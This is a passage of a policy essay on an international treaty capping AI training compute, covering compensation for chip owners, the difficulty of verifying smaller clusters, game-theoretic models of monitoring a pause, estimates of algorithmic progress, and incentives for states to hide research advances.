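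Under a 2020 law to end coal power by 2038, Germany promised €4.35 billion to its two main operators of lignite (brown coal) mines and power stations, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. In 2022 RWE agreed to end its coal power by 2030 for no extra money, which suggests that the original payment was generous. Critics had already said that rising carbon prices would make many of the plants unprofitable anyway. For power stations burning hard coal, the government held auctions in which owners named the payment they would accept, and it lowered the maximum price over time. In the first auction, owners agreed to close 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for about €317 million, much less per gigawatt than the lignite companies received, though those companies also had mines to restore.

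Compensating chip owners would cost far more. The four large American companies spend about $2 billion a day, so in a few days they spend as much as donors gave the Multilateral Fund in more than thirty years. The change would also be easier to reverse. Russia would have had to enrich the diluted uranium again to use it in a bomb, and a demolished CFC factory can't resume production. But an owner could quickly switch a cluster from running models back to training them, so a government that had paid the owner to stop training would have to keep checking how the cluster was used.

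### Would China pay the United States?

In the ozone and uranium cases, a richer party paid a poorer one. A compute cap would reverse this, because the United States owns most of the chips and would have the larger loss. As a rough illustration, the worked example's loss of 9% of the purchase price would come to about $66 billion on the four American companies' 2026 spending and $12.5 billion on the 13 Chinese companies'. If the two countries shared the total equally, China would owe the United States about $27 billion. (This treats all the spending as chips, so it overstates the loss.)

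Beijing seems very unlikely to pay that. A Chinese leader would have to explain why the country was compensating Amazon while Washington refused to sell it chips. Washington doesn't need the money, and it would be giving up its lead. A government that thinks this lead protects it from China would be unlikely to sell it to China for what four American companies spend in two weeks. Each country would almost certainly have to compensate its own companies, as Germany did.

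Access to computing might be a better incentive than cash for countries with few chips. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If the United States and its allies rented idle chips for hospitals and universities in India or Brazil, the payment would compensate the chips' owners and give the late entrants something they want. A government can spend cash on its next data centre, but it can use monitored chips only for what inspectors allow. It would also lose access if it broke the rules or the treaty ended.

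China would be harder to persuade, though it would certainly value the computing. Moonshot AI warned that losing access to overseas chips could stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. But that warning came after Washington decided in November to restrict this kind of remote access. Tencent responded by considering whether to move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. After that, Beijing would be foolish to rely on data centres that an American president could switch off. Putting the monitored chips inside China would make them harder for Washington to disconnect, but China could then seize them if the treaty collapsed.

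Other benefits are easier to share because nobody can take them back. The parties could, for instance, publish medical discoveries made with approved models. Most governments would welcome this, but it is unlikely to decide whether a great power accepts a limit on its training.

### The owners' case against every cut

A cut in the cap imposes large losses on a few companies and spreads its benefits over everyone else. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. The owners of AI chips are such a small group, and each year's cut would give them a new reason to organise.

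In the worked example, the owner loses $9 billion if the cut goes ahead after two years. Spending $100 million to stop it is worthwhile if this raises the chance of success by little more than one percentage point. Delaying the cut by a year would also help, reducing the loss to $6 billion. Spending on this scale is realistic. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates opposed to strict AI regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, American owners who persuaded their government to withhold its approval would stop the cut in China too.

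Chinese companies have less freedom than American ones to fight their government, which disciplined its largest technology firms in 2020 and 2021. American negotiators might therefore expect Beijing to carry out a cut that its companies disliked, while Chinese negotiators would have good reason to doubt that Washington could. In China, resistance would more likely come from officials who have spent years and a great deal of public money building a domestic chip industry.

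Some owners might quietly welcome a limit, because the race is expensive and none of them can safely stop alone. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, and the market value of the big four fell by almost $900 billion after they reported results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Stan's *China’s AI financing gap* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models". Such a company would lose little from a limit that also stopped its rivals from training them. Google and Meta could fall back on advertising, much as DuPont could do without CFCs. Nvidia and the companies that rent out chips have no such business, so they would probably fight every reduction.

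## Should each reduction wait for better verification?

Owners and officials who want to delay a reduction can reasonably argue that nobody can yet check whether the other side is making it. Verification confidence, meaning how sure each party is that it would detect a serious violation in time to respond, would probably be low when a compute cap began. It could grow as inspectors counted chips, learned what ordinary work in a data centre looks like and cleared up a few false alarms. But if the parties hold the cap steady until inspectors are ready for a lower one, the inspectors' job gets harder in the meantime, because better algorithms keep shrinking the cluster a violator needs.

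### Smaller clusters are harder to find

In the illustrative case, the cap starts at 10^26 FLOP and the parties divide it by three every year. The table shows how many H100 chips it would take to reach each year's cap within a hundred days, and is based on about one kilowatt of power per chip.

| Years after the start | Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,700 | 12 |
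| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 3,900 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 1,300 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 430 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.2×10^24 | 145 | 0.1 |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 chips the equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In a test they cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do much better. Still, on these figures, satellites could just about detect a cluster built for the starting cap but not one built for the first reduction.

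The number of places to search also rises as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the size that matters by the fourth year.

Inspectors could cope better with declared chips, which they can watch whatever the cap is. They could also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, because few factories make them. The main danger would then come from chips that went missing before the treaty began. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

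Each reduction makes a hidden stock of chips more useful. At the rate used in the table, 10,000 secret H100s would need 117 days to reach the starting cap but less than a day and a half to reach the fourth-year cap. An error in the first count that seemed tolerable at signing could therefore wreck the agreement later.

Leaving the cap at 10^26 would make violations easier to find, but only because after two years an owner could legally do with 1,300 chips what took 11,700 at the start.

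### Inspections that reveal too much

More inspectors with wider access could find smaller clusters, but a government might refuse to let them in even if it meant to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. Monitoring must make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worthwhile (the transparency requirement). It also must not reveal so much about the first state's military that the monitoring state would do better to attack or start an arms race than to keep the deal (the security requirement). If the least monitoring that satisfies one state is more than the other can safely allow, they cannot agree.

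Without the security problem, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the state could open itself to inspection until its rival was almost certain to catch any violation. This is more hopeful about the commitment problem than the unravelling example, but it depends on inspectors seeing violations and nothing else of value.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. Saddam had other motives, including a wish to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of inspections. The naval treaties fit the theory better. Spies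 could count battleships under construction, so the powers could limit them without sending inspectors. Britain resisted inspection of its other forces because inspectors might have discovered their weaknesses.

A falling cap would probably make this conflict worse. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret weapons shift the balance more when the other side has none. They also expect inspections to be more intrusive when the forbidden equipment is small, has civilian uses and could be in many places. By the fourth year of the illustrative case, inspectors looking for 145 chips might ask to enter universities, company offices and military bases.

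Both governments would have secrets to protect in data centres, which may hold the weights of an unreleased model, the methods used to train it and work for the armed forces. China might fear inspections more because its government is generally more secretive, but the leading American companies have more to lose if Chinese inspectors learn how their models work.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, protects such secrets but makes inspections easy to block. A party could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. But the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China and the United States could each block visits to their own sites. The inspected country would also have to accept the inspectors, and no country would receive more than 20 such visits a year. Twenty might be enough for a few hundred large data centres but would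 be very few for thousands of small ones. The draft does let both governments gather their own intelligence and gives them all the technical body's information, which would matter a great deal if one of them kept refusing visits.

### What could inspectors establish today?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none were removed. New chips could instead report their own location, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reported location. Either method can establish where known chips are but cannot rule out unknown ones.

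Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep records of all its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the results match. If the records account for nearly all the chips' time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run. Rerunning the work safely would require a computing facility that both governments trusted with their companies' code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors also couldn't use records from declared sites to detect a secret cluster or secret improvements in algorithms.

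These tools are at an early stage. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research and development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reported in 2026 that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, but a government with secrets wants to avoid giving that access. A treaty signed today would therefore face Coe and Vaynman's problem at its worst.

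The best reason to wait is that better devices could verify a narrow fact without exposing anything else. IFP describes meters that infer from a data centre's power use what kind of work it is doing, and a trusted AI inspector that would read secret files, report whether the agreement had been broken and then wipe its memory. If such tools worked, a government could give its rival more confidence without giving away more information.

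Some verification methods would still stop working as the cap fell. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of dividing data centres into groups of, say, 128 chips, with connections between groups so slow that the groups could answer users' questions but not train a large model together. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. It would work well at the starting cap of 10^26 FLOP, which 128 H100s would take about 25 years to reach. But a single group could reach the fourth-year cap in under four months.

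### How long could monitoring keep up?

Gan also uses the model of an AI pause to work out how much monitoring two countries would need and how much they would pay for. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes development, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy from the leader as the gap closes. In the main version of the model, the leader has those 12 months to respond.

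Each country receives one of four payoffs.

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries keep to the pause | C | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | T | 3.2 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival breaks out | S | 0.6 |

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops AI further, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. So C, the payoff when both pause, is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and T, the payoff from an unanswered breakout, is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Since R, the payoff when both race, is higher than S, the payoff from pausing alone, a country that discovers a breakout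 would rather restart its own programme than keep waiting, which makes its threat to do so believable.

Let m be the monitoring rate, the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a breakout in progress. If the response window is w months, the chance of exposing it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. A country that breaks out gets R if its rival finds out in time and T if it does not. Complying is at least as good as taking that gamble when m is at least ξ/w. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the temptation to break out, and Gan defines it as

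ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

Monitoring also costs money. Each country pays η (eta) for each unit of m, and Gan sets η at 27. Neither will pay more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing, which is C − R, or 1.5. The most monitoring they will buy is therefore (C − R)/η = 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Cooperation is possible when the monitoring they need is no more than the monitoring they will pay for:

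ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

With these numbers, w must be at least 6.89 months. But the follower keeps adding chips during the pause, so its catch-up time shrinks.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
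| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 in the model, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation stops being possible at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. The model stops there because a later breakout could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule at the end of Gan's 36-month pause. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 14.8.

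The monitoring that sustains this agreement has only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough in the model because its governments care only about average payoffs, but a real government would probably want better odds. For a 50% chance at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.058 findings a month, already slightly more than they would fund. So a treaty could make cheating worse than complying on average and still leave each government too unsure of detecting it in time to sign.

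Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and no evidence shows what survival or control of AI is worth to a government. Other numbers can change the agreement considerably. In one version, Gan assumes that a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather be overtaken than join that race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. As safety research makes a race less deadly, cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1, but it ends at month 10.4. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in Gan's simulation a leader that waits out the whole pause while the follower passes it still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first.

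The model also describes a pause while compute grows, not a falling cap. The two are similar if the cap falls just fast enough to keep lawful models from improving. But monitoring would probably cost more each year under a falling cap, because the clusters to look for would get smaller. Suppose η rises by 20% a year and nothing else changes. Interpolating between Gan's catch-up times suggests that cooperation would end at about month 13. If better technology cut η by 20% a year instead, cooperation could last for the whole period the model covers. Whether to wait therefore depends on whether shrinking clusters raise η faster than better technology lowers it, and nobody has measured either rate.

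### Cut first, verify first or test before each cut?

The parties could make the first reductions immediately and rely on satellites, spies and inspectors in declared data centres. This would work best for the early caps, because only a large cluster could break them. IFP expects intelligence agencies to play a large part if governments reach a deal before better verification technology is ready. But the evidence of compliance would get weaker with each further cut, and a government that wrongly suspected a breakout might restart its own programme.

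Rival states could instead get verification working before they limit anything. In an appendix to the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage version of this approach, which they call a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend.

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, make limited declarations about their chips and start research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before major training runs.
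3. They negotiate the ban on large training runs while testing ways to check how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on making superintelligence safe.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September resembles part of the second stage, but they have not yet published the chip declarations that belong to the first. The plan has no dates and no test that each later reduction must pass. Once the agreement was in force, the technical body could test new models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the thresholds should change, but nobody would have to show that inspectors could enforce the new thresholds.

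The history of missile limits shows both a benefit and a drawback of waiting. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed on limits in 1972, in the SALT I treaty. Coe and Vaynman compare the two negotiations and conclude that an agreement became possible because each side could now monitor the other well enough without inspectors. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had increased its land-based long-range missiles from roughly 200 to about 1,500. Delay would create a further problem for AI limits, because the clusters to be detected would shrink, while missile silos remained just as visible to satellites. After a two-year delay, a system tested on 11,700-chip clusters would have to find 1,300-chip clusters.

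A third possibility is to tie each reduction to a verification milestone, a test on which inspectors must first reach an agreed pass mark. The test has to match the next cap rather than the present one. For example, before the cap fell to 1.1×10^25 FLOP, inspectors might have to find eight of ten 1,300-chip clusters hidden by a neutral referee. IFP proposes something similar as a competition. Teams would run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. IFP also proposes building a pilot data centre designed for verification and having intelligence agencies try to defeat its safeguards. It suggests that the American and Chinese governments use their AI dialogue to discuss which tools they would accept.

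Verification milestones would show the parties whether they could enforce a cut before they depended on it. START I set fixed dates for its phases instead, but its inspectors did not have to look for smaller missiles each year, as inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters under a falling compute cap. The most sensible approach for compute seems to be a mixture, in which the parties make the first cut or two with the methods they have, since waiting would gain them least there, and require tests before the cap reaches clusters that nobody can reliably find.

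### When a milestone becomes an excuse

A government that wants to avoid a reduction can make sure the milestone is never met. It can refuse access to a test site, argue about the pass mark or delay money for the equipment. If the council decides by consensus whether the inspectors have passed, either government can block a pass by disagreeing. Three two-month disputes would delay a milestone from month 12 to month 18, less than a month before cooperation stops being worthwhile under Gan's baseline numbers.

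Governments could manipulate the test if they had to hide the clusters themselves. A government that wanted to prevent the cut would hide them as well as it could, so that the inspectors failed. One that planned to cheat later would hide them badly, let the inspectors pass and save its best methods for a real breakout. Having a neutral referee hide the clusters would help, although the referee might know less about how to do it than either government does.

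The talks on banning nuclear tests show how hard it can be to tell an honest concern about verification from an excuse. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground explosions. The Soviet Union offered two or three and had long complained that inspectors would be spies. Each side could sincerely say that it wanted a full ban and that the other's terms for checking it were unreasonable. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect for itself, but they did not ban underground tests. States did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

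The damage an excuse does depends on what happens after a failed test. If the cap stays where it is, the government that prefers the old cap gains from every failure. The parties could agree to make the cut anyway after a fixed delay, but they might then be enforcing a limit they could not check. The MIRI draft has a tougher rule for individual data centres, which requires owners to switch off any chips that monitoring cannot show to be compliant. If a failed test also meant switching off chips, both governments would have a reason to help the inspectors pass. The United States might find that hard to accept, because it has far more computing power to switch off than China does.

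## Would a compute cap start a hidden race in algorithms?

Even if inspectors could count every chip and check every training run, a state could lawfully pull ahead by finding a better way to train. Suppose a company can double the effect of its next run by spending either $1 billion on extra computing or $1.5 billion on research. It will buy the computing. If a treaty then forbids the larger run, research becomes the cheapest legal way to improve, and the company can put the $1 billion it would have spent on computing toward it.

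This reasoning assumes that developers can substitute research for computing power. If better algorithms helped only in larger training runs, a cap would make research less valuable too. Researchers disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, but rival powers have limited one kind of weapon before and kept competing in another.

### Cruisers and warheads

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 set a battleship ratio, which Japan later rejected, but no limit on the number of cruisers. It required only that each cruiser weigh no more than 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches. Navies soon treated these maximums as the standard. By the early 1930s Britain and Australia had built 15 such heavy cruisers and Japan had built 12. The United States, Britain and Japan failed to agree on cruiser limits at Geneva in 1927 and did not agree on numbers until 1930.

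The treaty was only part of the cause. Britain already had cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons, which is one reason negotiators set the limit at 10,000 tons, and Japan had designed its first heavy cruisers before the conference met. All three navies would have built cruisers anyway. But the treaty freed money that would have gone on battleships. It also pushed all three navies towards the largest permitted size, because none wanted ships weaker than its rivals could build.

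In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range missiles, but not the number of warheads on each missile. By 1975 the Americans had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, for a total of 1,650. By then the Soviet Union was also deploying multiple-warhead missiles.

The freeze did even less to start this competition than the naval treaty did to start the earlier one. American engineers had developed multiple warheads in the 1960s, largely to get past Soviet missile defences, and the first Minuteman III missiles carrying them were in silos by 1970. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 removed most of the need to overcome such defences, but deployment continued. The American government did not much want to limit a technology in which it led. Henry Kissinger, who oversaw the negotiations, later said he wished he had thought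 harder about the consequences of multiple warheads. Under the freeze, though, adding warheads became the main way for either side to enlarge its missile force.

AI companies already compete hard on algorithms, so a cap would not start that race. It could change how much money goes into it and how much of the work states keep secret. Rivals would find this work harder to monitor than the naval powers found each other's cruisers, because satellites can't observe training methods.

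### How fast are algorithms improving?

The usual baseline is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho's team compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year, with a 95% range from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

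Two studies from December 2025 found faster progress. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. To measure how much capability extra compute adds, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, which share methods and data and differ mainly in size. When leading models improved by more than their extra compute could explain, Ho and colleagues credited the rest to better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Much of the uncertainty comes from the Llama comparison, because the first two generations give estimates of fivefold and fourfold and the third gives twentyfold.

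MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. For each level of capability, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached it with the least compute to date. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and when he weighted the levels by his own judgement, the estimate rose to 60-fold. He expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. An inspector would worry about catch-up progress because it determines how soon a small cluster can reproduce a known dangerous capability. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such lines are based on only a handful of models, and that one of Scher's capability levels implied progress of 30,000-fold a year.

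Controlled experiments give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Newer methods and data together cut the compute needed by only 1.57-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared older and newer designs at small scale, extrapolated to larger runs and estimated an efficiency gain of 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023.

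The last column of the table shows how strong the best lawful run would be after three years if the parties divided the cap by three each year. Strength is measured in start-year compute, where 1 means no change.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Best lawful run after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 | 0.14 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | – | 0.34 |
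| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5–64, with updated data | 1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1–50 | 8 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2–50 | 37 |
| MIRI | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2–200 for the forecast | 150 or 8,000 |

These studies do not all measure the same thing. For example, the experiments leave out post-training, while Scher includes it. Still, depending on the actual rate of progress, a treaty that assumed threefold progress could cut the strongest permitted model to a seventh of its starting level or let it grow thousands of times stronger. Rival governments could each cite a respectable study, one to argue for a slow reduction and the other to demand a fast one.

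### Does better research need bigger runs?

Most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Epoch AI reports a 6.3-fold advantage at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3×10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352-fold at 2023 budgets, about 10^22 FLOP. A better balance between model size and data adds another 3.7-fold, and improvements that work equally well at every scale add only 2.6-fold.

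If this is right, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Developers confined to small runs would get less out of each new method and might not recognise the best ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Other innovations might work well only at large scale, and under the limit nobody would discover that.

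If a method's advantage grows with compute, a falling cap would restrict training runs more than the simple formula implies. Suppose the advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Cutting the cap tenfold would also halve the advantage, so the effective compute of the best lawful run would fall by a factor of 20 instead of 10.

But the evidence for this is thin. The experiments on the older design stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate more than a hundred-thousandfold. They estimated the total gain at 6,930-fold in an earlier version of their paper and at 3,360-fold in the current one. The 2024 baseline study had concluded that scale has a negligible effect on the gains.

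*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing went into the original papers behind 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of these innovations. The Transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

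The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one measures how much a method helps in use and the other measures how much compute it takes to discover. The Transformer took little compute to discover and became most valuable at large scale. Even the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is 25,000 times the compute used in the original Transformer paper, which leaves researchers a lot of room to experiment. The caps that Barnett studied also restrict a researcher's total computing, whereas a treaty cap would restrict the size of each run but not the number of small runs a laboratory could do.

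Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so he missed their failures and most later tests at scale. The compute used to develop an innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, the median innovation that requires training runs will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap near that level would start to hold research back.

Past research may be a poor guide to what scientists would do under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because their budgets were growing. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for methods suited to small runs. A government could also hire more researchers to make up for the missing computing, but economists don't yet know how well that would work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*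 (2025) finds that research labour can readily replace computing in one model, but can hardly replace it at all in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Well below the frontier, better methods matter much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on one test fell 50-fold in about two years. A cap would probably slow the best models a good deal but do less to stop small runs from catching up. Slowing the best models would be a real gain for safety, but the cap would still have to keep falling. Epoch AI observes that models kept improving in a recent year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

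### What Chinese developers did with fewer chips

American chip controls offer a rough test of whether scarcity speeds up research. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had adapted for China to comply with American rules, and presents efficient models as one way Chinese developers adjusted. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and argues that the shortage forced them to pioneer efficient methods. It cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But that study covers chip companies, and patent counts are weak evidence of how well anyone trains a model.

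Mertens and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that a shortage of chips leads developers to use compute more efficiently. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while Microsoft, which had no shortage of chips, used it about 60 times as efficiently. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek because their measure counts help from stronger "teacher" models as efficiency, and small models seem to gain more from such techniques.

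Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have invented with unlimited chips. Chinese developers were also trying to catch up with American companies that kept building larger models, and they could learn from those models' outputs. If a cap bound both countries, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. The Chinese experience shows that good researchers can do a lot with limited hardware, but it is weak evidence that a shared limit would make them work faster.

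### Why would a state hide a discovery?

So far "ratchet" has meant a limit that tightens over time. Economists also use "ratchet effect" to mean that people hold back because good performance will earn them a harder target. The standard example is the Soviet factory. If it beat this year's target, planners raised next year's, so managers who expected this produced less than they could.

Martin Weitzman worked out the incentive in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). Suppose a manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target, planners add a fraction λ of any excess to the next target, and the manager discounts the future at a rate r. An extra unit today earns b now but costs the manager some bonus later, because it raises future targets. Its net value is

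b × r/(r + λ)

If r is 0.25 (matching the discount factor of 0.8 in the unravelling example) and λ is 0.5, the extra unit is worth only a third of the bonus. If planners ignored past performance, λ would be zero and the manager would gain the whole bonus.

A falling cap creates a similar incentive if the parties base each cut on the progress they observe. Suppose State B discovers a method that makes any run four times as effective. If B reveals it, State A copies it, the parties cut the cap by an extra factor of four, and both states can do only as much as before. If B keeps it secret, the common cap stays higher and B's best lawful run is four times as effective as A's.

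B has more reason to hide its discovery than the Soviet manager had to hide his spare capacity. The manager lost the bonus on whatever he didn't produce, but B can use its method while hiding it. Under the MIRI draft B could also veto the cut, but then A would know that B objected, and A would still have the method. However, a company that sold its best model would reveal that it had a better method, because customers' tests would show that the model was better than its training compute could explain.

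Companies already keep methods from their competitors. Under a cap, governments would have a reason to help protect those secrets. Estimates of progress based on released models would then be too low, and the parties would cut the cap too slowly. State A could not tell whether State B had found nothing or was hiding what it had found, so it would be tempted to assume the worst and do more secret research.

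If the schedule of cuts were fixed in advance, B could not keep the cap high by hiding its method, though it would still want to keep the method from A. The parties could also easily choose the wrong schedule, since estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold a year.

### MIRI's ban on research

The draft by Scher and colleagues deals with this problem by restricting research itself. Parties would prohibit work that advances general AI capabilities towards superintelligence or that makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would also check that developers use only approved methods, for example those on a whitelist, in training runs that need approval. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. These checks would greatly reduce B's reward for secrecy, because B could not lawfully use its discovery in any run large enough to need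 approval.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for going so far. If efficiency kept rising threefold a year, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too or give up. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing that a cap would hardly affect it.

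Enforcement would be difficult, and counting chips would not be enough. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, while the draft allows clusters of up to 16 outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring people as well, through interviews with researchers, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work. They think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

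In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concedes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centres may not open its classified research programmes either. He replies that a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing, but this may be too hopeful. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and Western governments did not grasp its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The size of the workforce did not expose the programme, though the MIRI draft should do better than the 1972 treaty, which had no inspectors. Barnett also warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

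The other main objection concerns scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they argue that a compute cap would fail without the ban, that the ban would exempt specific uses such as self-driving cars, and that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that a superintelligence under human control might give far more power to perhaps one to ten people. This reply will persuade readers who think superintelligence could arrive soon, but those who think it is distant will mostly worry about the surveillance.

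It may also be hard to keep the ban narrow. In small-scale experiments by Patel and Han, better data saved about three times as much compute as better models did. A ban that left out work on data would miss much of the progress, but one that included it would affect far more than a few specialists, because people select and clean text for many harmless purposes. A whitelist could handle this better, because it restricts what developers may use in a training run rather than what people may study.

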